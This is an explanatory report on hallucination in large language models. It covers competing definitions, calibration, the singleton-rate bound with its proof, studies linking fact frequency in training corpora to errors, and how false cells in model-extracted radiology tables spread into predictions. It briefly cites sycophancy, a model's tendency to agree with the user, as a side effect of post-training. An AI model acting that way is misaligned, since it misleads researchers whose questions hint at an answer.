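# Hallucination in large language models and how it affects predictions built on their output

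## What hallucination means and how model output becomes data

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Some of that text is false, or unsupported by a document the user supplied, yet reads just like the rest. Researchers call this hallucination. The best-known cases come from chatbots, where a person reads the answer and may notice the mistake. But hospitals, companies and research groups also use these models to fill in tables that other programs then use in calculations. Tracing a false statement into those calculations requires a rough idea of how the models work and shared definitions, which are surprisingly hard to agree on.

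### How a model comes to produce text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are strings of characters that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single letter. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the name contains, it answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials. At each step, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. This loop is called next-token prediction, and no part of it checks facts. Developers can attach a search engine, but the same loop still produces the text.

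The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus, and adjust the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, reports that some of them were trained on about 22 trillion tokens. The data mixes web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, and includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Synthetic text is usually the output of earlier models, so a new model learns partly from what older ones produced.

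Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may continue with another question. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers and then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring procedure rewards the better ones. Post-training has side effects. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* warns of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which is a problem when a researcher's question already hints at the answer.

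### Contradicting the source, going beyond it, and being wrong about the world

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses two invented examples to show the main division between types of hallucination. In the first, a user asks for a summary of a news article. In the article, a company reported quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion and missed analysts' expectations, but the summary says it exceeded them. Anyone with the article can find the error. In the second, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the output names Haruki Murakami. The winner was Jon Fosse. A checker has no source text to compare with this answer and has to look up the winner elsewhere.

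A statement can also go beyond its source without contradicting it. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* gives a medical example. The models summarized reports on thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from a brain artery after a stroke, and one small model described an arterial segment that the report never mentioned. The statement could be true of that patient, but it doesn't belong in a summary of that report.

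The word "hallucination" has several meanings because its use has changed over time. According to Liu and colleagues, machine translation researchers first used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the document did not support, even a true one. They also distinguished "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which the source cannot confirm. When people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the word came to include false statements about the world. In this report, it means a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its input does not support.

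### Why researchers dispute the definition

That definition is one of several with good arguments behind them. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the prompt gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives, and the model answers that Holmes is a fictional character without a real address. A summarization researcher would call this a hallucination because it overrides the source, while a researcher who tests general knowledge would call it correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that to settle such a case, one must first state which reference counts as true, what part of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. An output then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard.

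This is helpful for tables. If the task is to copy findings out of a radiology report, the report is the reference, and a cell that repeats the radiologist's mistake is not a hallucination. But Liu and colleagues use the label "unknown" for claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts, and do not count them. That seems too lenient for extracted data, because a "yes" for a finding the report doesn't mention is an error that a user of the table needs to know about.

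*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, defines hallucination differently, as output that is inconsistent with the prompt or the training data. It treats truth about the world as a separate matter, called factuality. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it names Tokyo. The answer is out of date but agrees with the training data, so it is not a hallucination under this definition. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and is asked where the document says they were held, the answer "Paris" is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. *HalluLens* also redefines "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the training data, so the term now has two meanings in the literature.

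Their practical reason is that the two problems have different remedies. Having a model abstain, by answering "I don't know" instead of guessing, reduces fabrication without adding information, while supplying documents adds information. The distinction matters to anyone looking for causes, but it matters less to the person who uses the answer, because a wrong value does the same damage whatever its cause.

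Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be stated confidently to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word for errors that come without any expression of doubt, because such errors give the reader no cue to check them. They found that only 35% of papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported having done so in their own work. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore include answers in which the model expressed uncertainty, and two such rates may not measure the same thing. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education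 and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool their results, partly because the definitions differed.

Some authors would drop the word "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that in psychiatry a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. They prefer "confabulation", the production of false memories without intent to deceive, but concede that fewer people know the term. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree for text, but stress that the behavior is similar while the mechanisms are quite different. Official usage has partly followed. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from NIST, the US government's standards institute, lists the risk as "confabulation" and notes complaints that "hallucination" and "fabrication"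 attribute human traits to software. The same complaint seems to apply to "confabulation", which is also the name of a symptom in patients.

"Confabulation" has conflicting definitions too. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* restricts it to answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the correct target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues use the word for nearly the opposite, an error that persists under every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting they try. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after the finding that people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah.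 The wrong sotorasib answer would probably be a semantic illusion by their test. "Hallucination" is a poor metaphor, but most readers know roughly what it covers.

### Calibration

A language model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. Among the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.3, for example, about three in ten are right. A weather forecaster is calibrated in the same sense if it rains on about 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

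Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is calibrated but does not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Calibration also does not prevent false statements, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it makes some of them unavoidable in base models. The probability usually does not appear in the text either. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting a day-month answer only if the date was known. Read in that format, the answers were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Together the answers look like guesses, but a user who asks once sees a single definite date.

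If a calibrated model fills a thousand cells in a table and assigns each entry a probability of 0.9, about a hundred entries will be wrong. The probabilities show roughly how many entries are wrong, but not which ones. If the table stores only the entries, the probabilities are lost, and its users can't use them to estimate even the number of errors.

### From report to table

In machine learning, "structured prediction" traditionally refers to methods that predict several connected outputs together, such as the grammatical analysis of a sentence. This report uses the term more broadly for any model output with a fixed form, such as a record, a label, a link in a graph or a risk score. A record follows a schema, which lists the fields it must have and the values each may take. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) reports that models hallucinate less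 often when they select from a short list of options than when they compose free text. This is plausible because a model restricted to a list cannot invent a drug or an artery. But a wrong choice from the list still fits the schema, such as a "yes" when the correct answer is "no".

Hospitals want such records because radiologists mostly describe scans in free text, which is hard to search or count. Templates with fixed fields would solve this, but according to *Structured Transformation of Unstructured Prostate MRI Reports Using Large Language Models*, they have been only partly adopted, one reason being the time data entry takes. A language model can convert reports after they are written, including thousands of old ones at once.

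*CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation* describes a hospital case of this kind. The researchers were charting the normal size of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, and needed scans without relevant disease. They ran 9,622 radiology reports through a version of Meta's open model Llama 3 adapted to German. For each of five findings, including stroke and enlarged ventricles, the model returned either "yes" or "no/not mentioned", with a short explanation. Based on these answers, 6,516 cases went on to the next step. To check the screening, a doctor read 471 randomly selected reports without seeing the model's answers. The "no/not mentioned" category combines reports in which the radiologist looked for a finding and ruled it out with reports that never mention it, so some information is lost even when the model answers correctly.

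Suppose a hospital keeps a table like this for general use. One report does not mention the size of the ventricles, but the model enters "yes" under "enlarged ventricles". That entry can become data in three ways.

It can serve as a feature, an input variable of a predictive model. The hospital might use age, medication and the findings in the table to estimate each patient's risk of falling. The false "yes" then changes this patient's score. If the hospital also used this row to build the model, the error has slightly changed the weight of enlarged ventricles in every other patient's score.

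The same cell can serve as a label, the value that an analysis treats as the right answer. An engineer might train an image classifier on the scans using the table's labels, and so teach it that this normal brain has enlarged ventricles. An epidemiologist might use the column as the outcome in a regression to study which patients develop the condition. Researchers can use the values in a similar way to select a study group. In the CT study, a false "yes" could exclude a healthy brain from the reference group, and a false "no" could include a diseased one.

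The cell can also become a premise for further reasoning. A second language model reads the row and drafts a letter telling the patient's doctor that the ventricles are enlarged and the patient has complained of unsteady walking, so a specialist should look for hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. Every step after the false cell may be sound. Kim and colleagues describe how models tend to "snowball" in this way, elaborating on a flawed premise so that the text stays coherent with it. NIST gives an example in which a false summary of a patient's records leads doctors to a wrong diagnosis. One bad cell is enough to cause this kind of error, whereas in a regression it is one among thousands.

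An error in the letter is at least a sentence again, so a doctor who reads that the ventricles are enlarged can doubt it and open the scan. Even that safeguard is modest. *Multidisciplinary attitudes towards LLM-structured oncologic CT reports* cautions that high reader ratings for completeness and precision are not evidence that a conversion was free of unsupported additions or altered measurements. An error in the table is harder to notice. An impossible value, such as a patient aged 300, is easy to spot, but a false "yes" looks like every other "yes" in the column, and the programs that use the column treat them all alike. This raises the questions of how often such cells arise, how they affect the predictions and conclusions that rest on them, and whether anyone can find them in time.

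## Why error-free training text would still lead to false statements

Some of a model's false statements come from its pretraining corpus, which contains many errors. But Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, even with error-free training text, a calibrated base model gets a certain minimum share of one large class of facts wrong. That minimum depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the corpus.

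### Prediction and truth

Their starting example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well. But if the same model writes such a sentence from scratch, the sentence will look right and almost certainly be false, because very few of the possible combinations of person, dish, place and day ever happened. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, but people mostly use the resulting models to write.

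The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule determines. A model that has learned to compare numbers from other examples can tell that 572 is smaller than 120,523. But it can't work out a stranger's birthday or what they ate for lunch from the rest of the corpus, so if the corpus doesn't mention such a fact, the model can only guess.

The 2024 proof covered a model that produces statements without being given a question and cannot abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues added questions and "I don't know" answers to the model in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of their preprint. They also derived the result from a more general one, which connects writing true statements to recognizing them.

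### The "Is it valid?" problem

The plausible texts of some kind, such as all statements that give a named person a birthday, can be divided into a set of valid texts, V, and a set of errors, E. These sets contain |V| and |E| texts. Let p(x) be the probability of text x in the source of the training data. That source has no errors, so p is zero everywhere in E. After pretraining, the model has its own probabilities, q(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability that q gives to E, which is how often the model produces a falsehood.

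In a hypothetical test, a classifier labels texts as valid or invalid. Half of the texts come from p and are therefore valid. The other half come from E, with every false text equally likely. The share of texts it labels wrongly is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". This is an ordinary classification problem, like telling cats from dogs in photographs, and researchers know a lot about what makes such problems hard.

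A language model can sit this exam without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to mark a text valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E| and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any language model

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid texts to false ones. It is usually small. For example, a person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates. The term δ measures a form of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the threshold and the total probability of those same texts under p. If both corrections are small, a model that often fails the exam must also often write falsehoods.

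A case with one person shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the model has learned nothing about her birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the exam, so err_iiv is 1/2. No text has a probability above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is almost the same.

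The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are the false texts it accepts. Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the exam, but the model produces each accepted one with probability greater than 1/|E|. The model's error rate above the threshold is therefore at least twice the classifier's.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. Let B be the set of all texts below the threshold. Its valid texts make up p(B)/2 of the exam, so twice the misclassification rate here is p(B). The model gives B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ, because the model's probabilities and p both sum to 1 and so differ by the same amount below the threshold as above it. At most |V| of the texts in B are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so errors receive at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the results for texts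 above and below the threshold gives the bound.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A large δ would make the bound useless, but there is a reason to expect a small one: pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −log q(x) over the training text, and it is high when the model gives a low probability to text that occurs.

Suppose a model gives 60% of its probability to texts above the threshold, but those texts make up only 50% of the training source. Multiplying their probabilities by a factor s slightly below 1, then rescaling all probabilities to total 1, lowers the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the magnitude of the loss's slope at s = 1 is exactly δ. If δ is not zero, an adjustment of this kind can still lower the loss, so training that reaches a minimum should already have made it. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment,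 at least approximately.

A small δ is a weak requirement because a model can meet it without having learned anything, like the forecaster who announces 30% every morning. OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4 are consistent with the argument, but calibration is much harder to measure on freely written statements than on multiple-choice questions.

### Facts that appear once

A model's performance on the exam depends on what the corpus contains. A good enough model can recognize a person's correct birthday if it is in the corpus, but no model can if it is missing. Calculating the bound therefore requires knowing how much is missing, which is hard to count.

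The Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and which I. J. Good published in 1953, solves this problem. It estimates the probability that the next example will be new as the share of examples so far that appear exactly once. This works because, when the examples are shuffled, the last one is new exactly when it appears nowhere else in the collection. Every example is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is new equals the share that appear once.

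For facts in training data, this share is the singleton rate, sr, which Kalai and Vempala called the monofact rate. It is the number of questions that the data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. The theorem assumes that nature picked each right answer at random from the possible ones, independently of all the others, so the rest of the corpus contains no hints. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

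err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for sampling error, since the singleton rate only estimates the missing share.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this by treating the answer to a missing question as if it were drawn at random after training. This changes nothing, because the model has never seen the answer. If the classifier accepts 100 of the 365 dates for some person, it rejects the true date with probability 265/365 and accepts, on average, 100/365 of the wrong ones. The average of these two error rates is 1/2, whatever the number of accepted dates. Missing questions therefore add half their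 weight to err_iiv, and the factor of 2 in the general bound restores the full weight.

The errors that the theorem guarantees concern facts the model never saw, not facts it saw once. The number of facts it saw once only indicates how many it never saw. The supplement constructs a model that remembers every answer in the training data, including those that appeared once. On questions missing from the data, it abstains as often as the training source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. This model is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is at most sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N, where |E| is now the largest number of wrong answers, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum error rate from the singleton rate alone. A real network may also forget facts it saw only once, which would add errors that the theorem does not cover.

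### The birthday example in numbers

Suppose 20% of the birthday examples in a corpus appear only once and δ is zero. With 364 wrong dates per person, the term 2/|E| subtracts about half a percentage point. The rest of the subtraction depends on the number of examples. The last column gives the limit for the model that remembers everything.

| Training examples | Subtracted for sampling (percentage points) | Guaranteed minimum error rate | Upper limit for the constructed model |
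|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The theorem guarantees a lower minimum error rate for a million examples, but a model trained on a smaller corpus isn't necessarily more truthful. The 20% figure is assumed, not measured. The error rate weights each question by how often it comes up in the training source, so Einstein's birthday counts far more than a village mayor's.

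Every corpus repeats the capitals of countries many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem does not imply that models must make errors about them. Models rarely get capitals wrong. Larger corpora may not push the singleton rate for other facts towards zero, because Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears only once however large the collection grows. Obituaries and minutes of public meetings will probably keep adding facts that appear only once.

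### Experiments with controlled repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models small enough to control closely. The simplest were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were film records with six entries, including an actor, a director and a year. Such a model makes mistakes by combining parts of different records, such as one film's director and another film's cast. Miao and Kearns varied how often records repeated, trained each model on 10,000 of them and had it generate another 10,000. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The theorem would require nearly 100% at the top end if the models were perfectly calibrated, but it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the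 singleton rate.

They then fine-tuned (trained further) two sizes each of the older language models T5 and GPT-2 on 10,000 invented biographies. Models trained on data with fewer one-offs again hallucinated less. They also tried to make the models overconfident. In one run, where 27.65% of the training facts were one-offs, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each during the last third of training. Miscalibration rose, as intended, and the smallest T5 model's hallucination rate fell by about 40%.

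The GPT-2 models did not show the 40% reduction. Early repetition reduced their hallucination by only 8–10%, and late repetition increased it. Most current chatbots share GPT-2's basic design, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide. The 40% also applies only to text that the model produced freely. When Miao and Kearns prompted the model for a particular detail, its accuracy stayed at about the level it had before the repetition, while ordinary training kept improving it slowly. A model that recites the same 500 biographies more often will make fewer false statements without having learned anything new. This helps little when the model has to fill in a table, because somebody else has chosen the rows and the model can't keep to those biographies.

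Deduplication is the common practice of removing repeated passages from a corpus so that a model learns general patterns instead of memorizing particular texts. Miao and Kearns see their results as a challenge to doing this everywhere. The theorem supports that view less than it seems to. Removing copies raises the number of singletons, the facts that appear only once, but removes no fact from the corpus. The estimate also assumes independent draws, and a deduplicated corpus no longer consists of them. Any harm would have to come from networks remembering repeated facts better. The experiments do support putting some chosen repetitions back, at a stage of training that suits the model's design. Miao and Kearns warn that this could bias a model towards the repeated facts, and that too much of it could impair the learning of rules.

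Reducing the number of one-offs in training data may also reduce a model's correct guesses. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. With more one-offs, the model produced more correct formulas that were not in its training data, but also more false ones. The gain in correct formulas remained when they held the number of different combinations fixed, so variety alone does not explain it. Guesses beyond the data can succeed in chemistry because it has regularities that birthdays lack. A model trained never to guess beyond its data would miss those correct formulas too.

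### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several authors have argued that hallucination is inevitable. The singleton theorem does not show this, and Kalai and Vempala warned against reading it that way. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample in their preprint: a program that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood. The bound allows this because the program gives "I don't know" far more probability than ordinary text does, which makes δ large.

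The theorem applies to calibrated models, and base models tend to be calibrated because of how developers train them. Post-training can change their calibration. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. One reason it hasn't is that common tests give no credit for abstaining.

Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent false statements. For the setting without questions, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data almost certainly gives some to falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. If it spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false, because falsehoods vastly outnumber truths. If it concentrates on a few, it has no basis for picking true ones. A larger corpus doesn't remove the problem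 as long as the model goes beyond it. The proof doesn't cover the counterexample, because the database never goes beyond its data and the calculator follows the rules of arithmetic, which breaks the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use computability theory to draw a much stronger conclusion, that any model used as a general problem solver must give wrong answers to some inputs. They define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a computable function that gives the correct answer to every input. No model can learn all such functions. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that this holds for any architecture, training data or prompt.

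Such proofs typically use a diagonal argument. The prover lists all possible models, then constructs a set of correct answers that differs from model 1's answer to question 1, model 2's answer to question 2, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. The logic is sound, but it guarantees only one error per model, possibly on a question nobody would ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the impossibility result but argues that such errors can be rare enough not to matter.

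Xu and colleagues' result also depends heavily on how they define hallucination. If the correct function gives an answer and the model responds "I don't know", the two disagree, so the definition seems to count an honest abstention as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues agree that some problems, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message, are too hard for any computer, but they treat "I don't know" as a valid response to such problems, not an error.

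*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) studies a trade-off closer to the practical problem. A model is given examples from an unknown set of valid texts and has to produce new ones. It should produce only valid texts and be able to produce the full range of them, a property called breadth. For many kinds of sets, a model that goes beyond its examples cannot do both. It either produces some invalid texts or covers only part of the valid range, a failure called "mode collapse". *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for every rate of hallucination, there are collections of such sets that a model can handle at that rate but not at any lower one. Researchers do not yet know when a model can gain breadth by accepting more errors.

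These results are compatible. A model can avoid false statements by leaving things out, and the disagreement is over whether it still counts as doing its job if it does. In a table, the omissions are empty cells, and the number a user should accept depends on how much harm a wrong value would do.

### What the singleton rate does not explain

The theory does not explain invented references well, although they are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Researchers publicize their work, so an article's title usually appears on its author's web page, in several indexes and in other articles. Few references should therefore appear only once in the training text, so the minimum error rate that the theorem gives for them is low. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. This is consistent with the theorem, since the actual error rate can be higher than the minimum, but something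 else must cause these errors.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that errors may come from the model itself, because some models cannot represent a distinction however much data they are trained on. Their example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence with "He" should end with "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of" to predict the next word in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. If both sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. The general bound covers such cases too, because a model that cannot tell valid texts from errors fails the "Is it valid?" exam, whatever the reason.

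One explanation for invented references is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Kalai and Vempala add that a network has to store titles alongside everything else it has learned, so it may lack the capacity. Both explanations are plausible but remain conjectures. The general bound is compatible with almost any rate of invented references, so predicting the rate would require measuring how well a model distinguishes real titles from invented ones.

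The singleton rate also gives no minimum hallucination rate when the answer is in a document that the user supplies. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for errors in that case, since statements that don't match the source can be discarded. They note that OpenAI reported a larger reduction in this kind of error for GPT-4 than in errors about the world. A model doesn't need to remember a finding in a patient's radiology report to copy it into a table, so it may not matter that the finding appears nowhere in the pretraining corpus. The theorem applies much more directly if the same table has a column that the model must fill from memory, such as the year a little-known drug company was founded.

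## How the coverage and quality of the training corpus shape errors

The singleton theorem gives a minimum error rate for facts absent from a model's training corpus. It doesn't cover how well real models learn the facts that are in the corpus, and it assumes that the corpus contains no errors. Some researchers study these questions by counting the documents in a real corpus that mention a fact and comparing the counts with a model's answers, which can show only a correlation. Others change the training text and train again, which can show a cause, but they usually do this with models much smaller than the ones people use.

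### Facts with more documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

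The counts are rough. Only a third of the 300 documents the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question, so a count of ten may include just three or four documents that state the fact.

People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues then tested the cause directly by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many documents, while both models did badly on questions with few. The experiment shows that the model's knowledge comes from these documents. It doesn't show how many are enough, because the researchers removed all of a question's documents and never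 just some.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and measured each subject's popularity by visits to its Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 got 19% right and an open model with only 6 billion parameters got 15%. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. Giving the models a retrieved passage helped a lot with rare subjects, although it sometimes misled large models about popular ones. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare questions.

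That forecast now looks too pessimistic. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It separated storing a fact from recalling it. A model has stored a fact if it can supply the missing detail when shown the passage that led up to it, and knows the fact if it can also answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may say correctly where Oasis played their first gig but fail to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

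GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Recall differed much more. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model could recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning reduced this gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

Large models therefore still make more errors on rare facts, though rarity may not be the cause, and most of these errors no longer come from a failure to store the fact. Because the companies don't publish their training text, page views are used as a proxy for how often a fact appears in it. Facts on even unpopular Wikipedia pages are well documented compared with most facts, so the result is weak evidence about more obscure ones, such as the birthday of a village mayor who has no page.

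### Corpora that anyone can search

For some models, such as the OLMo 2 family, researchers can count mentions in the training text. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used four-option multiple-choice questions to compare frequent entities (people, places, concepts and so on) with entities that appear exactly once in the corpus. They also asked about events after the model's release, which the corpus can't contain.

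| OLMo 2 model | Frequent entities | Entities that appear once | Events after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 86.5% | 53.6% | 33–34% |
| 13 billion parameters | 87.7% | 60.9% | 36–38% |
| 32 billion parameters | 92.2% | 68.2% | 44% |

Random guessing would get 25% right, so even the smallest model seems to have learned something from single mentions. It still got nearly half of those questions wrong, and the theorem's minimum doesn't include such errors.

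The figures for later events are probably too low. Ye and colleagues excluded every question that any of the models had answered correctly in an open-ended version, to ensure that the answers were unknown. They also counted only exact names, so an entity that appears once under its usual name may appear elsewhere under another.

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) studied Pythia-12B, a model whose training text is public. Its accuracy rose with the number of times the corpus mentions an entity, and also with the number of times the corpus uses the particular name in the question. So if a table lists companies under their former names, a model may do worse at filling in the other columns.

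*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) examines nanochat, a family of small models trained on about 97 million educational web pages. Models with around 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions answered by more than 50 pages as on questions answered by one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, answered almost nothing correctly, however many pages contained the answer. On questions whose answers the researchers could not find in the corpus, a model with 1.9 billion parameters got only 0.8% right in one set and 1.5% in another.

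Gu and colleagues also gave the models a passage containing the answer. Accuracy on questions from Google searches rose from about 20% to about 50% in the 1.9-billion-parameter models. Frequency still mattered, though less, and the models were better at finding an answer in the passage when the training corpus also contained that answer.

A model copying a fact from a document may not need to have seen that fact in training, but earlier exposure seems to help, at least in small models. The evidence is only correlational, though, and questions about facts outside the training corpus may be harder for other reasons.

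### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. They measured it in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. A birth date drawn from their 67,200 possible dates takes about 16 bits. Adding a birth city, university, major and employer brings the total to about 47 bits per person.

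After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, mostly in varied wording, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. After only 100 exposures, they stored half as much. At the higher rate, a model with 100 million parameters can store the facts about roughly four million of these people. The number of exposures determines how much a model can store per parameter when there is more to learn than it has room for. A model can still learn a single fact from fewer than 100 exposures, since OLMo 2 correctly answered most questions about entities mentioned only once.

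By this measure, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Other estimates vary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites one of about 3.6 bits per parameter, and another that memorizing every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. It seems unwise to use any of these numbers to decide whether a particular model has reached its storage capacity.

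To save memory, people often compress a model by storing each parameter with fewer digits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that compressing to 8 bits per parameter did not reduce the knowledge a model stored, but compressing to 4 bits reduced that knowledge to 0.7 bits per parameter. If a hospital runs a heavily compressed model on its own computers, that model may therefore lack facts that the original had.

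### How learning proceeds

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues used similar biographies to follow how a model learns. At first, the model learns only general patterns, such as how common each university is, and makes the same predictions for everyone. It then stops improving for a while, and this plateau lasts longer when the data contains more people. The model begins to connect particular details with particular names only after the plateau ends.

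Before a model starts learning about the individual people in its training data, it spreads its predictions over the possible values of an attribute in proportion to how common they are. Once it does, it also makes confident, wrong predictions about people who are not in the data, though on average it is less confident about them than about the people who are.

Repeating text about some people more often than others shortened the pause but slowed learning about the rarest ones. Training first on a small group of people and then on everyone left the final model with more knowledge. Like Miao and Kearns's experiments, this suggests that well-timed repetition can help. Both studies are controlled experiments that show cause, but they used small models and very uniform text.

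When Zucchet and colleagues continued training a pretrained model on biographies of new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the original people within a few hundred steps, and by then it had learned hardly anything about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies repaired part of the damage.

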